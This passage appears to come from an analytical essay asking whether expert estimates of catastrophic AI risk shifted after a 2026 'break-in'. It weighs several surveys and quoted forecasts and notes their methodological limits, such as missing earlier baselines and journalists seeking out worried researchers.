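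Researchers at MIT also provided a baseline shortly before the break-in by asking 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds in late 2025. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that the experts thought 18 of the 24 were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a far lower bar than extinction. Because the question specifies an event and a date, asking the same experts again would be a fair test of how the break-in affected their views. No later round seems to exist.

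Several people have given alarming estimates since July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes a safety researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic who put the chance of this above 10% in the next ten years. NDTV reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, puts it at about 10%, potentially over the same period. But neither article compares these figures with what the two men thought a year earlier, and they may have believed the same thing before anyone asked. Journalists are also more likely to seek out worried researchers after a frightening incident, so more of these quotations would appear even if nobody had changed their mind.

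The AI Futures forecasts come closest to a before-and-after comparison, since the same group published updates in April and August 2026. Its dates for automated coding moved only slightly, but someone could become much more afraid of AI because of the break-in without expecting automated coding to arrive any sooner.

From October 1 to 9, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian article, reports that 22% of them thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. The survey also asked whether self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, which 30% found very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible. "Very plausible" could mean 20% to one researcher and 80% to another. Playtech mentions no earlier round of the survey.

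Almost 40% of the same researchers wanted developers to slow down work on the most advanced systems. On November 7, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping that work. The difference between these figures doesn't necessarily mean that opinion shifted in a month, because Sandle's figure also includes researchers who want to stop the work, and he may be describing the same survey.
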